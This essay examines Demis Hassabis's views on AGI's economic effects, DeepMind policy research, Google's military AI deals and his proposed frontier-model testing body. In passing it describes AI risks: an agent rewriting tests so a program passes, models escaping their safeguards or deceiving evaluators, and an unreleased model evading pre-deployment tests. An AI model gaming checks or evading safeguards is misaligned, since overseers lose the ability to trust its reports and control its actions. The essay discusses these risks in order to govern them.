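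Burleigh contrasts this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could automate half of entry-level roles within five years, which could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. US unemployment peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

Hassabis was describing what usually happens in the end, and Amodei what might happen by about 2030. Both could be right if AI destroyed jobs quickly and better ones appeared slowly. Roughly this happened in the Industrial Revolution, when British output per worker grew much faster than wages for about half a century before wages caught up. Hassabis conceded to the Guardian that the revolution hadn't benefited everyone equally, but said "we wouldn’t wish it hadn’t happened". That is easier to say two centuries later than it would have been at the time. If the AI revolution is ten times faster,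 as he expects, wages might also catch up sooner. But in Britain the catching up depended partly on trade unions and wider voting rights, which AI doesn't obviously speed up.

Hassabis's own definition of AGI raises a more serious difficulty. New jobs appeared in the past because machines took over some tasks and left others to people. A system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind could do most of the new jobs too. It couldn't replace physical work, until robots improve, or work that people want a human to do. Nursing is a fair example, but only about 2 percent of American workers are registered nurses, and they spend a lot of their time on records and medication. Teachers, carers and performers would add to the number, but the survival of some jobs is weak evidence that most people will have better ones.

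So far, the evidence from 2026 is more favorable to Hassabis. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) report in *Organizing Intelligence* that they see no big effects of AI on employment, though they do see leaner startups, flatter hierarchies and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. All three wrote the paper at Google DeepMind, so they are hardly neutral, but they have no obvious reason to understate the power of AI.

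This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which has more than three years left. The total could also hide the damage he predicted, because a company that keeps its experienced managers but stops hiring graduates will show little change in headcount at first. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. If so, the unemployment rate would be a poor early warning.

### What DeepMind has published since

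In January 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a Chief AGI Economist and described the economy as one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about a world after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). That September it launched the DeepMind Institute, directed by Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, which publishes essays on AGI by its own researchers and outsiders. Several of the essays address questions that Hassabis had left open when speaking to Wired and the Guardian.

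The most practical work is on economic policy. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for managing disruption from AGI. A DeepMind paper with the same title uses an automated multi-agent system to assess 24 policies in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, designed to hold up reasonably well in any of these scenarios.

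A negative income tax pays money to people whose income is below a certain level and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $12,000 a year and the payment shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone with no income receives the full $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000. At $24,000 the payment reaches zero, and above that people pay tax as usual. People still have a reason to work because earning more always raises their total income, which it wouldn't do if the payment fell by a dollar for every dollar earned.

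This suits an uncertain future well because the government automatically makes more payments as AI destroys more jobs. It looks affordable even if nobody works. Paying every adult in the United States $12,000 would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of current US output. Twelve thousand dollars isn't much to live on, but if AI doubled output, a payment of $24,000 would take the same share.

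The policy only partly answers Levy. It shows how a country could share abundance, but his complaint was that rich countries don't share what they have. Those countries have known about negative income taxes since at least the 1960s. The policy also doesn't settle who pays. If hardly anyone works, nearly all the money has to come from the owners of capital, including Alphabet's shareholders.

A negative income tax also doesn't change who owns capital. For a future with unprecedented unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests basic income, but also sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing, which would give the public part of the capital. Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers in that scenario. Jacobs and Imas judge policies by their effect on people's agency and democratic power as well as their welfare, so they address the question that Hassabis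 avoided in the Guardian.

People also get more than money from work. Gabriel's *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews research on people without jobs, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. Their wellbeing depends a great deal on whether they left work by choice. It also depends on social norms, the safety net, and whether they have other sources of what work provides, such as volunteering and hobbies. A retiree and someone replaced by an AI system might therefore feel very differently about receiving the same payment.

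*The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), the institute's October essay on when AGI will transform the economy, accompanies the paper by Imas, Koh and Legg. They ask why the economy has changed so little when AI has become so capable. They answer that organisations do most of the economy's work, and AI agents are still bad at working together.

In their model, output depends on competence, which is how good workers are at their tasks, and on coordination, which is how well they work together. A team can be far more competent than its members. In one example, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an overall competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill holds back the work. A writer with the opposite scores also has 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has 5. An AI system with an overall competence of 3 would beat any of these people alone but not the team. This is a point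 in Hassabis's favour, since it gives people a way to stay useful even when AI is better than each of them.

Coordination limits how large a company can usefully get. More people can divide up the work, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. If c measures coordination, the best number of workers in the example is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. For the coders and writers, c is 0.75, so the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. AI agents might coordinate that well because copies of one model can pass each other everything they know. Past that level of coordination, the modeled economy can switch suddenly to giant AI companies, and people can lose their jobs just as suddenly.

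Imas and colleagues think current systems are well short of this. They cite experiments from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because of problems such as lost context. Those figures are old by AI standards, but Imas and colleagues add that OpenAI's researchers still find it hard to get thousands of agents to divide up work on mathematical problems.

Their model also gives a less optimistic picture of wages than Hassabis gave Wired. The coders in the example earn well above what they could get elsewhere, partly because coders are scarce. Companies can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, so people whose skills AI can match may lose that premium. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios based on their assumptions. One assumption is that every active firm breaks even, so the model leaves little room for what Hughes fears most,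 a few owners collecting enormous profits.

Stephen Cave directs a Cambridge centre that studies the future of intelligence. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough and that people must decide what transformations they want from AGI. He proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" informed by the twentieth century, when several governments did terrible things in the name of a perfect society. This is a useful correction to Hassabis, who tends to describe the future as something that AGI will bring if all goes well. But people who agree that they should choose may still want different things, and those who would lose the most from sharing will also have a say.

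DeepMind's economists have therefore answered the critics better than Hassabis did, especially on how to share the gains. They have said much less about why the people who own the AI would agree to share them. The DeepMind Institute describes its essays as conversation starters that "should not be read as Google's official view", so its proposals don't commit the company to paying for them.

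## The risks Hassabis named and what he proposes

Hassabis's prediction of abundance depends on everything going well. In a TIME interview published about five weeks before the Wired one, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he described two main worries. The first is misuse risk, that people or states could turn a capable AI system to harmful ends. The second is technical risk, that the system itself could behave harmfully or escape its safeguards.

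Misuse is hard to prevent because the abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous. Hassabis, who called the problem "a really hard conundrum", gave the example of a system for finding cures that could find toxins instead. A company can try to let scientists use its model while keeping out criminals and hostile governments. It can check who its customers are, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and cut off suspicious accounts. But these controls stop working once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because users can run their own copies and train the refusals out of them.

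Technical risk would remain even if every user were trustworthy. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. Checking the customer's identity wouldn't have prevented this. The remedies are to build systems that behave reliably, to understand what they are doing, and to set limits that they can't remove. Hassabis stressed these limits because he expects AI systems to improve themselves.

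Reducing one risk can make the other worse. For example, publishing a model lets outside researchers look for faults in it but gives up control over who uses it.

Hassabis wouldn't say how likely a loss of control is. He told Perrigo that very smart people disagree, so nobody knows enough to quantify the risk, and that control might be easier than expected. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a blunter account of the disagreement from Aaron Scher, who wants to halt the creation of superintelligence. Scher says some experts put the chance that AI kills everybody at 5 percent, some at 40 and some at 90. Even 5 percent is far more risk than people accept from any other technology, so the disagreement is not reassuring.

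### A race that nobody can leave alone

Competition makes both risks harder to manage. A lab that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers and researchers to a lab that doesn't, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the lab. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that safety gets harder as AI becomes more of a race, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety.

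His point about nations applies more to misuse than to technical risk. Suppose five labs have equally capable models and four of them keep theirs from criminals. The criminals will use the fifth, so the four have achieved little. Partial agreement is more useful against technical risk. If each of the five labs independently has a 2 percent chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. If four of them halve their risk, that chance falls to 5.9 percent.

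Hassabis was pessimistic about getting any agreement. "Just look at climate," he told Axios. He told Perrigo that countries wouldn't act together fast enough to make a meaningful difference to climate change, so better technology would have to solve it, and he compared AI to the cavalry. This is awkward for his argument, because he wants AI partly to make up for people being bad at cooperating, but thinks making it safe requires them to cooperate within a few years. The best reply is that far fewer people have to agree on AI, since only a handful of companies can build the most advanced systems, while cutting emissions means changing how billions of people live.

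Hassabis has led one of those companies, and every model Google releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The usual defence of people in his position is that if cautious leaders left, less cautious ones would set the pace. Working at the frontier of AI also gets him a hearing. According to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft were among those who praised his proposal for new rules in July 2026. But the defence only works if he can make Google more careful than it would be without him, and his record on military AI suggests he often can't.

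### The military pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis got the company to promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. In 2018 he also signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He was also warning about that race the same month.

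Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI, and Hassabis said he hadn't. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win, and that anyone could already use open models for anything. He said DeepMind would concentrate on what it was best at, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

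The argument about cyber defence is good, but it justifies only cyber defence. The claim about principles is much weaker. A ban is useful because it still applies when someone is convinced that the benefits outweigh the harms, and Google had replaced its ban with a weighing of the two.

In January 2026 Hassabis told staff that DeepMind was "leaning more" into defence work and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach, according to Claw Times's summary of a Business Insider report. That year the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, recounts in Transformer that Anthropic refused and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which hurt its business. Google signed a contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to a summary in OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher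 Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

More than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he messaged Hassabis directly as a last attempt to stop it. Hassabis told him to send his proposal to two policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed.

Hassabis may have been overruled, as Mowshowitz allows, but if so, his strategy of steering Google from the inside was failing. The contract also shows that his description of misuse is incomplete. He talks about keeping AI away from bad actors, but a government with a signed contract passes any check on access. Only limits on what customers may do, like the ones Google removed, would apply to that government.

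Andreas Kirsch, who works at DeepMind, says Hassabis chose to rely on trust instead of formal governance, and quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." By July 2026, Hassabis was proposing a governance structure for the whole industry.

### A watchdog for frontier AI

Hassabis wrote on 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that the most advanced models were already causing problems for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. Later, he wrote, people would have to keep control of self-improving AI agents and deal with problems nobody has identified yet. He thought all of this was manageable given enough time, but that the field and society weren't giving themselves that time.

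He proposed that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street under a federal regulator's supervision. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, all frontier models, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin, would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market.

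The body would assess the risk of misuse by measuring what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields. It would assess technical risk by checking whether AI agents try to get around their safeguards or show signs of deception, and whether people can read the reasoning they produce. The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

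Hassabis told Axios that the global AI watchdog he proposed should ideally be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do if a model proved dangerous. This is a little unfair, since in the mandatory stage a model that failed couldn't go on sale in the United States. Eli Tyre, also quoted by Mowshowitz, raised an objection that is harder to answer, asking whether a company could escape the tests by never releasing its model and using it only to build better AI. Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January, uses it for research until June and then releases it. It would share the model in May at the earliest, after four months of use. That may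 be early enough to prevent misuse by the public, but the model could escape its safeguards in February, before the lab had shared it.

### Rules that suit the rule-makers

Some critics think a plan like this would favour the big AI companies. Peter Wildeford argued that modelling the body on FINRA raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Mowshowitz agrees, and says a FINRA for AI would also need a government agency above it, as FINRA has. Critics also worry about the body's funding, most of which would come from the companies it tests, and about the cost of complying. A test that takes 30 days and a large safety team is a small expense for Google but a big one for a new competitor.

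Hassabis responds that the rules would exempt anything below the frontier, including most of what startups and universities build. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. These measures address much of the objection. But he also said frontier status would be a "prestige kind of asset", and if customers come to see it as a mark of quality, it will help the companies that already have it.

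The exemption could also weaken the protection against misuse. Hassabis wants the body to raise its benchmarks as AI improves. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack in 2026 might fall below the frontier by 2028 and escape testing, though it would be just as useful against a target with old defences. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities, but then more small developers would have to take the tests every year.

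### Slower, but not badly regulated

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

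A month later he sounded much less keen on rules. According to 澎湃新闻, he told the Wall Street Journal that legislating in a hurry, before people understand the technology, almost inevitably produces the wrong regulation, and that this is worse than none. The same month he called for a balance between regulation and opportunity (The Irish Times, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026). In a post on 1 December, he endorsed remarks on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called regulation and governance "very important" (IT之家, *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险*, 2026).

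These positions are consistent if he objects to rules that are hard to change. Suppose a new rule has a 40 percent chance of being right, and that each quarter a right rule does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 1 unit of harm. A law fixed for five years, or 20 quarters, has an expected value of 20 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −4, so it is worse than no law. Now suppose an expert body that is no better than legislators at writing rules replaces a wrong rule every quarter, again with a 40 percent chance of getting it right. The chance that the rule is still wrong in quarter n is 0.6^n, and the expected value over the five years is about +17 because the experts get more attempts.

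This assumes that the body can recognise a wrong rule within three months and that no single mistake is catastrophic. Hassabis wrote in July that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. If that is a reason not to pass laws, it is also a reason to doubt his tests once they become compulsory. He now expects AGI in two to three years, so it could arrive before people understand it well enough to pass laws.

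A slowdown would help with this by allowing more time for understanding to catch up, but someone would have to enforce it. Companies that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, and each would have a reason to cheat. Amodei has proposed a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the one that regulates American aviation. Such an agency looks better suited to enforcement than a body that starts out voluntary. Either plan needs Washington's support. Hassabis told Axios in July that he was hearing "very positive" noises from the Trump administration, but in September the president blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns.

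Hassabis has also had less control over Google's own pace since he stopped running DeepMind day to day in August. When Google announced the change, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said, "We have to accelerate all this work", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Have the risks grown?

Misuse risk has probably grown since the Wired interview, because the models can do more. In July 2026 Hassabis called the cyber risks from AI "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, by early 2028, those cyber abilities and much worse biological and nuclear ones could be in open models that no government can control. In June the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to give its next model only to partners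 the government had vetted, before releasing it publicly in July. These restrictions show that officials feared misuse, but they aren't evidence that attacks took place. They also show that governments can still restrict access to a closed model, which they couldn't do with one that people had already downloaded.

The conditions for technical risk have arrived sooner than Hassabis expected. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away". Fifteen months later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that frontier models were beginning to automate research and showing new forms of autonomy. More autonomy doesn't mean a system will misbehave, and better safeguards could offset the added risk. Humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing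 infrastructure, but that may change soon, since Anthropic was saying that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.
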